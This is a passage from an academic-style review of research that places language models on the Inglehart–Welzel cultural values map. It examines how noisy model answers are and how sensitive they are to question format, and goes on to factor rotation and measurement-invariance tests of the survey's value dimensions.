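Each country's point is an average of its respondents' answers, whereas a model at temperature zero behaves like a single respondent. A model that picks "most people can be trusted" is therefore scored like a country where everyone gives that answer, although no such country exists.

This can matter a lot, as the invented averages from the Karsenia example show. Suppose a respondent is very happy, trusts most people, has signed a petition, chooses both post-materialist aims and finds homosexuality always justifiable. The five standardized answers average 1.7, which gives a horizontal position of about 5.3, while the published map ends at about 3.5. Many Swedes could give those five answers, and they would all be placed far to the right of Sweden's position on the map.

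Part of the distance between a model and a country can therefore come from comparing one set of whole-number answers with an average. Some newer variants reduce this problem. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asks each model for the distribution of answers and converts it into a mean comparable to the survey's. It also weights the items on each axis equally, so the human and model answers go through the same calculation. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the survey questions with scenarios and rescales the probability of the model's choice to the range of the original question.

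### Twelve models from several parts of the world

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the original study in 2026 with a wider range of models. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and nine small models with public weights. The small models included four from China (Qwen2.5 in three sizes, and Yi-6B) and AceGPT-7B, a Saudi-Chinese model trained for Arabic.

Two of the twelve models left too many questions unanswered to be placed on the map. The other ten were all in its self-expression half, including the four Chinese models, whose horizontal positions ranged from 1.81 to 3.38. The average position of the ten was (2.97, 0.59).

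GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the reference point of (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the original study. This agreement deserves less weight than the general pattern because they describe the reference point once as the average of the GPT models and once as GPT-4o alone. Their coordinates, which are based on country averages, are also not strictly comparable with the original ones.

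They conclude that the Western tilt comes less from training data than from the instrument, which projects answers to ten English questions onto two dimensions. They argue that if training data were responsible, models built for other populations should be closer to those populations, and the Chinese models are not. The argument has some force, but a model from a Chinese developer may still have learned from a great deal of English text. The Arabic model would have been a better test, but its answer on national pride was missing. When they filled in a neutral value as an illustration, the model landed near East Asian and East European countries, with no Arab country nearby. That placement is unreliable because one of the ten answers was made up.

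### How much of a position is noise

The more original part of Nguyen and Ahmad's study asks whether a model's answers are stable enough to give it a position at all. They wrote each of the ten roles in three tones: the standard one, a friendly one that invites the model to share its thoughts, and a "combative" one that asks for a direct, decisive answer. For each model and question they then calculated three standard deviations:

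- $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of the answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the model's random choices.
- $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread across the thirty wordings.
- $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the average answers of the different models.

The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) compares the first two with the last:

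$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

On the happiness question, which has a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4o's answers varied by 0.32 across seeds and 0.38 across wordings, while the models differed from one another by 0.59. The ratio of GPT-4o's combined variation to the difference between models is (0.32 + 0.38) / 0.59, or 1.19. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so a single run cannot reliably distinguish that model from the rest.

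Of the 117 model-question pairs, 49 (42 percent) had a ratio above 1, and 14 had a ratio above 2. The table combines these results with the positions under the standard tone.

| Model | Origin | Horizontal | Vertical | Median NSR | Questions with NSR above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
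| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | US | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
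| AceGPT-7B | Saudi-Chinese | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

The figure of 42 percent depends on how the two sources of noise are combined. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so statisticians usually combine them as $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}$. That formula would lower the happiness example from 1.19 to 0.84, below the threshold of 1. Across the full table of results, it leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs above 1, a little under a third. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that simple addition gives a larger number and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only when the aim is to show that a model is reliable. For the commercial models, addition also counts some noise twice, because the answers to the thirty wordings already include random variation.

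GPT-4o's worst result is 2.34 on the post-materialism index. The standard deviation across wordings is given as 1.14, which is impossible because thirty scores on an index from 1 to 3 cannot have one above 1.02. The calculation may have used the number of the aim the model chose instead of the index score. In that case, a switch from "more say" to "free speech" would count as variation, even though the index treats the two alike.

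The instability remains, but for these reasons the exact percentage should not carry much weight, especially since nine of the twelve models have eight billion parameters or fewer. The median ratio was 1.05 for the small models and 0.46 for the commercial ones.

The "signal" in the ratio's denominator is the spread between models. If every model gave nearly the same answer to a question, the ratio would rise, even if all of them were plainly closer to Sweden than to Jordan. A ratio above 1 therefore undermines statements such as "GPT-4o is more secular than Claude". It casts much less doubt on the finding that models in general lean toward self-expression, because that finding depends on differences between countries, which are often much larger.

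The effect of tone is easier to interpret because it is measured in map units. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the original study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both alternative tones moved the models toward the upper right. The combative tone raised them by an average of half a unit, toward more secular values, although no one would expect a brusque interviewer to have that effect on a human respondent.

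In a milder example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question on homosexuality differently from the reference prompt under 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad count any different number as a "sign flip", so a flip need not mean a change of opinion. The standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

A low ratio shows that a measurement is reliable (it comes out much the same each time), but not that it is valid (it measures what it is meant to measure). GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, the two steadiest models in the table, both have a median ratio of zero, yet one is at 6.05 on the horizontal axis and the other is so secular that it did not fit on the plot with the countries. Their answers are consistent but resemble those of no country in particular. Nguyen and Ahmad state that their test concerns only reliability.

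### Questions without answers

Tao and colleagues had to leave five countries off the map for lack of survey answers. All five have Muslim majorities, and the African-Islamic countries are farthest from the models, so including the five would probably make the average distances somewhat larger. Nguyen and Ahmad kept only countries with complete data on all ten items, which reduced their set to 88, mainly because several European countries had gaps.

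Data are missing when a model declines to answer or when the researcher's software cannot read its answer. In the original study, only GPT-3.5-turbo declined, and only on abortion and homosexuality. The paper reports two refusals on homosexuality in 1,070 attempts, but it also excludes Libya because the model refused that question in all ten wordings. That alone would be ten refusals, so one of these figures must be wrong.

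In the 2026 replication, Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty prompts, and AceGPT-7B gave none on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that safety training teaches models to avoid the questions that best separate cultures, so they expect more models to become impossible to place on the map.

The evidence for that trend is thin. The refusals that kept models off the map came from two small models, and both sometimes answered when the researchers raised the temperature. Llama answered the question on homosexuality in three of ten runs, and AceGPT answered the one on national pride in five. AceGPT also gave a usable answer about happiness under only six of the thirty prompts. Happiness is not a taboo subject, so some of these "refusals" may be formatting problems. But refusals occur with other questionnaires too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric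 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work that found refusal rates near 30 percent when researchers gave standard human scales to major models.

Some of the questions also make little sense without a country or a personal history. The default prompt describes an average human being, then asks how proud that person is of "your nationality" without specifying one. The post-materialism question asks about the aims of "this country", and the petition question asks whether the respondent has signed one. Refusing may be the most sensible reply to these questions.

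Nguyen and Ahmad leave out pairs with a missing answer, because counting them as zero variation would make the model that answers least often look the most stable. Rewording a question to get an answer can make the results noisier. AceGPT refused the original wording of one question, so they at first asked about "the role of God" instead, and the item became the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

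### Whether human structure carries over to models

Answers to different questions can be combined on the map because people's answers to them are correlated. Applying loadings estimated from human answers to a language model assumes that the model's answers are correlated in a similar way. If its answers change with the layout of the question, they may have no stable pattern for those loadings to describe.

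Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this kind of stability in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They did not use the map, but 180 of their questions came from a collection that draws partly on the WVS. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes don't affect a question's meaning, but they often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

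They also asked whether agreement with a culture on some matters predicts agreement on others, using the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which come from a different questionnaire. They grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions, then checked how well fewer dimensions could recover the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this result is a reason to be careful about judging a culture from a few dimensions, but it is little evidence about models in particular.

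Their test of cultural prompting had a worse result than the test on the map. When models were told to answer as someone from a given country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94, so another country's answers were still closer on average to a country's own than a model's imitation was. This does not contradict Tao and colleagues, who tested whether prompting brings a model closer to a country's answers, not whether it brings the model closer than another country. Some of the gap may again come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages.

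Khan and colleagues give another example of how a question's format can make a model appear to hold a value. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The map's prompts have a similar weakness because they also tell the model to pick one of the given answers and offer no "don't know" option.

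*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested how question format affects models' answers to the map's ten questions. Five models answered as a married, well-educated man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The researchers used the original answer options, the same options in reverse order, a statement that required a clear stance, and a statement the model could comment on freely. GPT-4o then matched the free-text replies to the survey's options. Two of the researchers checked a sample of these matches and agreed with about 96 percent of them.

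Reversing the scale had large effects. When GPT-4o played the man from Berlin, it rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, it answered 8, which equals 3 on the original scale. Kabir and colleagues also scored how well the ten answers matched each country's survey results, with partial credit for near misses. Reversing the options lowered GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh from 85 to 62 percent but raised Mistral Large 2's from 57 to 76 percent.

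They argue that free text shows cultural alignment better than closed questions. In English, one of the two free-text formats gave the best partial-credit score in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and country, while the original survey format did so in only two. The Bengali results are best ignored because, for all five models, three of the four columns repeat the English figures shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error. The comparison also uses only ten questions and sets one prosperous 52-year-old man against a whole nation. The human answers came from closed questions, so a free-text test does not match the conditions under which the benchmark was made.

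Every reply was usable with the closed options, but missing answers returned with free comment. Five percent of the replies for Germany and 7 percent for the United States fitted no option, mostly on God and abortion, while every reply for Bangladesh and, in a later check, the Philippines fitted one. Kabir and colleagues suggest that this reticence reflects secular, individualist societies. That is possible when a reply calls faith a private matter, but less convincing when the model says that, as an AI, it has no opinion.

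A direct test would be to collect many sets of answers from models and check whether the items correlate as they do in people. Psychologists call the underlying condition *measurement invariance*, which means that a set of items measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, treats measurement invariance as a requirement for any comparison of human and model scores.

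So far the evidence comes from personality and workplace questionnaires, and it is mixed. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found the expected structure in people's answers to two questionnaires but no meaningful structure in the models' answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested newer models and found that a questionnaire on work performance kept its human structure in all 30 models for which the analysis produced a solution. The similarity to the human pattern averaged 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and chance alone would give 0.37. On a questionnaire about engagement at work the similarity was higher, at 0.86, but chance would have given 0.76, and ten models did no better than chance. A high similarity score can therefore be very weak evidence when chance alone would produce a score nearly as high.

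*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that one dimension dominated the differences between 50 models across 45 questionnaires, which adds a reason to doubt that models need the same axes as people. If the same is true of answers to the map's questions, two models could differ on both axes for a single reason unrelated to religion or economic security. One way to check would be to run the same component analysis on the 107 sets of country-prompted answers that Tao and colleagues collected from each model, and compare the loadings with the human ones.

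## Whether the data show two axes or one line of development

One dimension may account for most of the differences between language models, and something similar may be true of countries. Inglehart and Welzel treat the map's two axes as separate dimensions, one for each stage of development. But they also expect wealth to raise a country on both, and the World Values Survey Association describes populations as moving from the lower left to the upper right as they become richer, better educated and longer-lived. If countries differ mainly along this diagonal, one could call it "development" and question what the two named axes add.

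### Fog's two factors

The Danish researcher Agner Fog has argued along these lines, using a much wider set of data than ten questions. In *A Test of the Reproducibility of the Clustering of Cultural Variables*, Fog (2021) used factor analysis, a relative of PCA whose dimensions are called factors, to examine which variables from cross-cultural studies go together. In *Publications on Regality theory and cultural selection theory*, Fog describes the paper as a meta-study of 31 published studies.

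The variables fell into two clusters, with strong correlations within each. Independent sets of variables produced the same two factors. The first, which Fog calls the *superfactor*, combines development and modernization with psychological traits such as collectivism, conservatism and "tightness" (how strictly a society enforces its norms). The second, the *East Asian factor*, combines several features of East Asian cultures and possibly differences in response style (such as avoiding the ends of an answer scale).

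In a 2022 follow-up with more statistics, the first factor explained 34 percent of the variance in the cultural variables and the second explained 15 percent. The first runs from poor and war-torn countries to the welfare states of northern Europe, roughly from Jordan to Sweden on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The second runs from East Asia to Latin America, roughly from the upper left of the map to the lower right. Fog concludes that several published maps contain the same two factors at different angles, and that the habit of rotating factors has hidden how similar the maps are.

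Fog's analysis also has two dimensions. The disagreement is over which two directions to name, and whether one of them matters much more than the other. A single development score would lose a good deal of information, because the second factor accounts for almost half as much variance as the first. For example, such a score would hide much of the contrast between Japan and the United States, which are both rich but far apart on the map.

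Calling the first factor "development" is also an interpretation. The factor combines economic, technological, institutional and psychological differences that tend to occur together, and factor analysis cannot show which of them causes the rest. Fog explains the factor with *regality theory*, according to which people prefer strong leaders, strict discipline and strict religion when their group is in danger, and equality and tolerance when it is safe. This resembles Inglehart's idea of existential security, and a line from war-torn countries to peaceful welfare states fits both theories, but their predictions can differ. In survey data from 79 countries, Fog found that only collective dangers such as war had these effects, while dangers to individuals could have the opposite ones.

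### Turning the axes

Suppose three countries have the positions (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), where the first number is self-expression and the second is secular-rational values. Turning the axes 45 degrees anticlockwise gives each country new coordinates:

$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad v = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new axis $u$ runs along the diagonal from lower left to upper right, and $v$ runs from lower right to upper left.

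| Country | Self-expression (x) | Secular-rational (y) | Along the diagonal (u) | Across the diagonal (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

In both systems, the distance from A to B is 2.83, and C is 2 from each of them. No survey of these three countries could show that one pair of axes is right and the other wrong, because both pairs describe the same three points.

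The two sets of axes describe C very differently, however. On the original axes, C is as self-expressive as A and as traditional as B, so a reader might ask why C has modernized in one respect and not the other. On the turned axes, C is halfway along the line of development and at one end of a second, unrelated dimension, so a reader might instead ask what C has in common with other countries at that end.

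Kaasa and Minkov, in *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022), tested this argument on real data from the WVS and the European Values Study. They found Inglehart's dimensions again, then turned them by various angles until they lined up with dimensions that other researchers had published. They conclude that there is "no right or wrong placement of axes". Minkov and Kaasa (2024), in *Aligning Schwartz's model of culture with that of Minkov-Hofstede*, go a little further and describe a default model on which the best-known models of national culture converge. Its map of cultures looks rather like a geographic map of the world. They call the Inglehart–Welzel model a rotated and flipped variant of it. (A flip reverses the direction of an axis, which leaves distances unchanged too.)

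Good predictions don't settle the question either. Inglehart and Welzel report that their model of wealth, workforce, communist rule and cultural zone explains 82 percent of the variance in countries' positions on the map. If the same factors are used to predict both coordinates, the total variance explained is the same for any pair of perpendicular axes, so those factors predict positions on Fog's axes equally well.

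Three patterns relevant to the causes of countries' positions are at least as easy to describe on axes turned by 45 degrees as on the original ones. According to Inglehart and Welzel's formulas, ten years of communist rule move a country up by 0.17 and left by about 0.18. On the turned axes, this is a single shift of 0.25 across the diagonal, with almost none along it. English-speaking countries differ from their predicted positions in the opposite direction, since they are more self-expressive and more traditional than their economies suggest. Protestant Europe is about half a standard deviation higher than expected on both original axes, which is a shift along the diagonal.

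Workforce data favor the original axes, because industrial employment substantially improves the prediction of the vertical axis, while service employment adds almost nothing to the prediction of the horizontal one. This would be good evidence for a distinct industrial stage if the effect of industrial employment remained after controlling for communist rule and cultural zones. The two-stage theory also predicts that the two changes happen at different times, which a single round of surveys cannot test.

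### Where a line of wealth would lie

The regressions also allow a rough estimate of the direction in which countries differ by wealth. GDP per person accounts for 14 percent of the vertical differences and 60 percent of the horizontal ones, so its correlations with the two axes are √0.14 = 0.37 and √0.60 = 0.77. Suppose that the axes are uncorrelated across those 64 countries and have equal spread. The direction that follows GDP most closely then rises 0.37 for every 0.77 it runs to the right, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. A country's position along that line has a correlation with GDP of

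$$\sqrt{0.14 + 0.60} = 0.86$$

and its position on the perpendicular line has none.

This supports part of Fog's argument. One line through the map tracks wealth better than either named axis, and the remaining variation can be described without reference to wealth. But the line is closer to the self-expression axis than to a true diagonal, and the gain over that axis alone (0.86 against 0.77) is moderate. The gain would be smaller if the two axes were positively correlated across these countries.

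### What does change the distances

Distances do change when one axis is stretched more than the other, and the map's final formulas do exactly this, with their factors of 1.81 and 1.61. Since distances depend on squared differences, a unit on the first component counts for

$$\frac{1.81^2}{1.61^2} = \frac{3.28}{2.59} = 1.26$$

times as much in squared distance as a unit on the second. The choice of axes then affects distances after all, because it determines which directions the formulas stretch. The table shows the three invented countries again.

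| Pair | Before stretching | Original axes, stretched | Turned axes, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.83 | 4.84 | 5.12 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 3.22 | 3.43 |
| B and C | 2.00 | 3.62 | 3.43 |

C was equally far from A and B. Stretching along the original axes leaves C closer to A than to B, but if the analyst rotates the axes before stretching, C stays equally far from both. The nearest country in a measure of cultural alignment can therefore depend on a scaling convention, but only when two countries are about equally close.

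The first component of a PCA varies more than the second, but analysts usually rescale both to a standard deviation of one before rotating them. This shrinks differences along the first component relative to those along the second. Fog's figures of 34 and 15 percent of the variance come from other data, but they give an idea of the size of the effect. With components of that strength, rescaling would make a given difference in the underlying answers count 34/15, or about 2.3, times as much in squared distance along the second component as along the first. Rescaling is reasonable if the two dimensions are equally important, but if cultures differ mainly along one of them, the map understates that difference.

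### Uncorrelated by construction

The same rescaling removes any sign in the cloud of points that one direction was originally stronger. When two scores are uncorrelated and have equal spread, they have equal spread in every other direction too. Varimax does not change this, because it only turns the axes and keeps them perpendicular and uncorrelated.

The lack of correlation between the map's two axes is not evidence that secularization and self-expression are separate processes, because the method makes the axes uncorrelated in whatever data the analyst uses. If the data are individuals' answers, country averages can still line up along a diagonal, since countries need not differ in the same way as individuals do. They cannot line up this way if the data are themselves country averages.

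Welzel's later indices drop the requirement that the two dimensions be uncorrelated. The secular values index and the emancipative values index each average their own set of items. Across countries, publics that score higher on secular values also tend to score higher on emancipative values.

How well one line can replace the two axes depends on how strongly the axes are correlated. For two axes of equal spread with correlation $r$, the variance along the diagonal is proportional to $1 + r$ and the variance across it to $1 - r$. The diagonal therefore has half of the total variance when the correlation is zero and 80 percent when it is 0.6, which is enough for one number to place countries fairly well. Turning Fog's two factors by 45 degrees without equalizing their spread would produce two axes with a correlation of (34 − 15) / (34 + 15), or 0.39. The data thus seem to fall somewhere between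 two separate axes and a single line.

Inglehart and Welzel came to doubt that the axes should be uncorrelated. In *Testing the Revised Theory of Modernization* (2015), written with Hermann Dülmer, they tested their measurements with a multilevel model, which separates differences between people in the same country from differences between countries. To get a reliable measure, they had to drop four items and let the two dimensions correlate. With the new measure, countries lined up more clearly along a diagonal that reflects economic development, and the deviations linked to cultural zones were much smaller.

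They take this as confirmation of their theory, and it does support the claim that values follow economic development, but it gives less support to the idea of two clearly separate dimensions. It also casts some doubt on how much of the lasting influence of religion and empire described earlier comes from the cultures themselves. If removing four items and letting the axes correlate shrinks that influence, part of it came from how the map was built. But the discarded items may have captured real differences between zones that have nothing to do with development, and dropping them would then be enough to make the measure line up more closely with wealth.

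### Ten questions out of hundreds

The choice of items matters beyond those four. Some questions outside the ten, such as the one about men as political leaders, correlate with the horizontal axis much more closely than the trust question, which is one of the ten. A researcher could build a reasonable horizontal axis from other questions.

A simple calculation shows what would happen to the countries. Suppose the items that belong to one axis have an average correlation of 0.5 with one another across countries, which is about what the correlations in the Denver memo imply for the horizontal axis. If two researchers each average five different items of equal quality, the correlation between their scores will be

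$$\frac{5 \times 0.5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} = 0.83$$

The two versions would look alike on a plot, but the difference between a country's two scores would have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.83)), or 0.58 of the standard deviation between countries. On the published map, that would be somewhat more than half a unit. GPT-4o's default position was only a quarter of a unit closer to Finland than to the Netherlands, so a different choice of questions could easily put it closer to the Netherlands.

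Published comparisons are consistent with this. Kaasa and Minkov took account of criticisms of Inglehart's choice of items and still found his dimensions. *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* used a method other than factor analysis and obtained the familiar layout, with Scandinavia in the upper right, the Chinese-influenced countries in the upper left and the African-Islamic countries in the lower left. Some countries were in considerably different places, however, so a country's exact position is much less robust than the overall arrangement.

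A sufficiently different set of questions can change even the arrangement of countries. According to Minkov and Kaasa, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of culture has no dimension that separates East Asia from Latin America and Africa. Rotating the axes cannot restore a difference that the chosen variables do not capture.

Other researchers think two dimensions are too few. In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (2018), Welzel and Sjoerd Beugelsdijk call Inglehart's approach "dimensionally reductionist" and combine it with the larger set of dimensions developed by Hofstede. Using data on 495,011 people born between 1900 and 1999 in 110 countries, they found that younger generations had become more individualistic and more joyous, much as Inglehart's theory of generational change would suggest. This supports the theory, because it seems to hold with a different choice of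 dimensions, but it also means that evidence for the theory is not necessarily evidence for the map's two axes.

### What it means that the dimensions recur

The usual defence of the axes is that studies keep finding them. Kaasa and Minkov's data came from 2017 to 2022, about two decades after the surveys Inglehart and Baker used. A pattern that lasts this long is unlikely to be an accident of one sample or one set of countries, and Fog's evidence from independent variables makes an accident even less likely.

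The two-dimensional arrangement of countries recurs, but the angle of the axes within it depends on the items and the rotation rule. Varimax rotates the axes so that some items load heavily on each one and others hardly at all. Researchers who ask similar populations the same ten questions will therefore normally get nearly the same angle each time. Fog's superfactor also recurs, and it belongs to a set of axes that point in different directions, so recurrence alone cannot show which set is correct.

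This affects how to read claims that the map is "validated". For example, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* cites Fog's 2021 study as support for the map's structure. The study supports using two dimensions, but Fog's main point is that the conventional names for such dimensions depend on rotation. The paper's own method largely avoids this problem because it describes each simulated person by answers to individual questions, which doesn't require interpreting the axes.

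Welzel now accepts a more modest view of cultural dimensions. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, describes them as constructs that researchers create to compare societies. The items in a dimension need not share a single underlying cause. On this view, researchers can use the traditional and survival axes to study religion and security separately, or the diagonal to study development, but neither choice shows how many forces shape a culture.

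## Whether the questions measure the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries on any pair of axes assumes that a given score means the same thing in each country. The map's weights are calculated from all respondents pooled together, so if acceptance of homosexuality goes with trust in one country and with distrust in another, no single weight suits both. Researchers usually check this assumption by testing for measurement invariance, the condition mentioned earlier for giving human questionnaires to language models. Survey researchers disagree about whether these value scores meet the condition and whether they need to.

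### Three levels of invariance

Consider the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, with answers from 1 to 10. Suppose the answer partly reflects an underlying trait, such as a general preference for self-expression. The usual model for person $i$ in country $g$ is

$$y_{ig} = \nu_g + \lambda_g \eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

The person's level of the trait is $\eta$. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit (the loadings described earlier are standardized versions of $\lambda$). The intercept $\nu$ is the expected answer of someone whose trait level is zero, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer.

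- *Configural invariance* requires the same items to reflect the trait in every country. For this item, $\lambda$ must be clearly above zero everywhere.
- *Metric invariance* also requires $\lambda$ to be equal everywhere, so that a given difference in the trait moves the answer by the same number of points.
- *Scalar invariance* requires $\nu$ to be equal too. Two people with the same level of the trait then give the same expected answer, wherever they live.

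The table compares three invented countries with country A.

| Country | $\nu$ | $\lambda$ | Expected answer at trait level 0 | Expected answer at trait level 1 | Lowest level that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | Scalar |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Metric |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Configural |

If the people of A and B had the same values, B's average answer would still be two points lower, perhaps because people there are reluctant to tell an interviewer what they think. In C the answer barely changes with the trait, and in D the two are unrelated. Comparing national averages, as the map does, requires all three levels.

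Researchers usually test for invariance with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the model to each group separately, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well, and check how much worse the model fits at each step.

### Tests of the map's own axes

The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) applied this kind of test to the map's two axes and to Welzel's newer indices of secular and emancipative values, using WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They found that the scores were mostly not comparable, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". They thought Welzel's indices might be getting closer to being comparable.

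Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that Alemán and Woods's test covered only four of Welzel's ten culture zones, three of them represented by a single country each. The four were sub-Saharan Africa and three Western zones. A sample like this can show that African answers have a different structure from Western ones, but it provides little evidence about Latin America, East Asia or the Orthodox countries. When Alemán and Woods tried to fit one model to all 98 countries, the calculation failed to reach a solution.

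Maksim Rudnev, who studies survey measurement, had the same trouble with the self-expression index in earlier work with Hermann Dülmer. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), Rudnev attributes the failure to too much variation between countries. That may be right, but these models often fail to converge when there are many groups, so the failure alone is weak evidence of such variation.

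The evidence is firmer for one of the ten items, the post-materialism index. Ippel, Gelissen and Moors (2014) tested it in ten West European countries over the period 1976 to 1997. According to the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values*, they found it comparable over time within almost every country, but not between countries. Inglehart first developed the index in these countries, so one would expect it to work best there.

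### Sokolov's test of emancipative values

The most thorough test is Sokolov's, and it concerns emancipative values, not the map's axes. The two overlap only in part, as the items in the four emancipative components show:

- **Autonomy:** independence and imagination are important qualities for children, and obedience is not.
- **Choice:** divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.
- **Equality:** the respondent rejects the claims that education matters more for boys, that men have more right to scarce jobs, and that men make better political leaders.
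- **Voice:** the respondent gives priority to free speech, to more say in government, and to more say at work and in the community.

Three of the five items on the map's horizontal axis (trust, happiness and signing petitions) are not on this list. Showing that the index does or doesn't measure the same thing everywhere therefore doesn't settle whether the map does.

Sokolov first fitted Welzel's model to 306,406 respondents from 99 countries surveyed between 1995 and 2014. The fit was mediocre, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.905, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a common benchmark. More seriously, the index failed even the configural test when he fitted the model to each of the ten zones in the 2010–2014 wave. In every zone at least one item had a standardized loading below 0.3, the usual minimum, and in some zones a loading was negative. He had to drop the free-speech item in five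 zones to reach a solution.

The table gives some of the loadings in five of the zones. The Sinic East is Welzel's name for China and its cultural neighbours, the Old West is mainly Catholic Western Europe, and the New West is the English-speaking countries overseas.

| Item | Islamic East | Sinic East | Old West | New West | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (autonomy) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
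| Men's right to jobs (equality) | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.24 | dropped | 0.34 |
| Free speech (voice) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| More say in government (voice) | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.39 | 0.87 |
| Homosexuality (choice) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Abortion (choice) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Divorce (choice) | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Part of the problem is the form of the questions. Respondents choose two aims from a list of four that includes both free speech and more say in government. Choosing one leaves less room for the other, which lowers the correlation between them regardless of what people think. The autonomy items also come from a limited choice, and Sokolov acknowledges that ordinary factor analysis does not suit such questions. But the equality items use ordinary agree-or-disagree scales, and they also fail. The loadings differ even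 among the Western zones, where Welzel would expect the most coherent answers.

The three choice items stand out for their solid loadings in all ten zones, so Sokolov tested them at the stricter levels. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI from 1.000 to 0.911, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.557. A fall of more than 0.01 conventionally counts as failure, so by that standard even the choice items are not comparable.

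Sokolov then tried a more lenient method, approximate Bayesian invariance. It assumes that the loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups, rather than being identical, and tests whether the data fit that assumption. He set the expected variance of the differences at 0.01, so about 95 percent of them should lie within 0.2 of the average. By this standard, the choice items passed across the ten zones.

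This pass depended on which item the model used as its fixed reference point. The test failed when Sokolov used homosexuality, and all three versions passed only after he raised the variance to 0.05, which allows differences of about 0.44. Some estimated differences were that large. In the Orthodox zone, the loading for homosexuality was 0.46 below an average of 0.89, so the underlying attitude affected answers to that question only about half as much as elsewhere.

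For individual countries, Sokolov used the looser variance throughout. Wave 4 clearly failed, wave 6 was borderline, and the other four waves passed. The countries that fitted worst all had Muslim majorities. In Pakistan's wave 4 data, the loading for homosexuality was 0.01, compared with an average of 0.63. Sokolov suggests that Islamic law treats homosexuality as a crime but allows divorce and abortion in some circumstances, so people there do not see the three as parts of one freedom.

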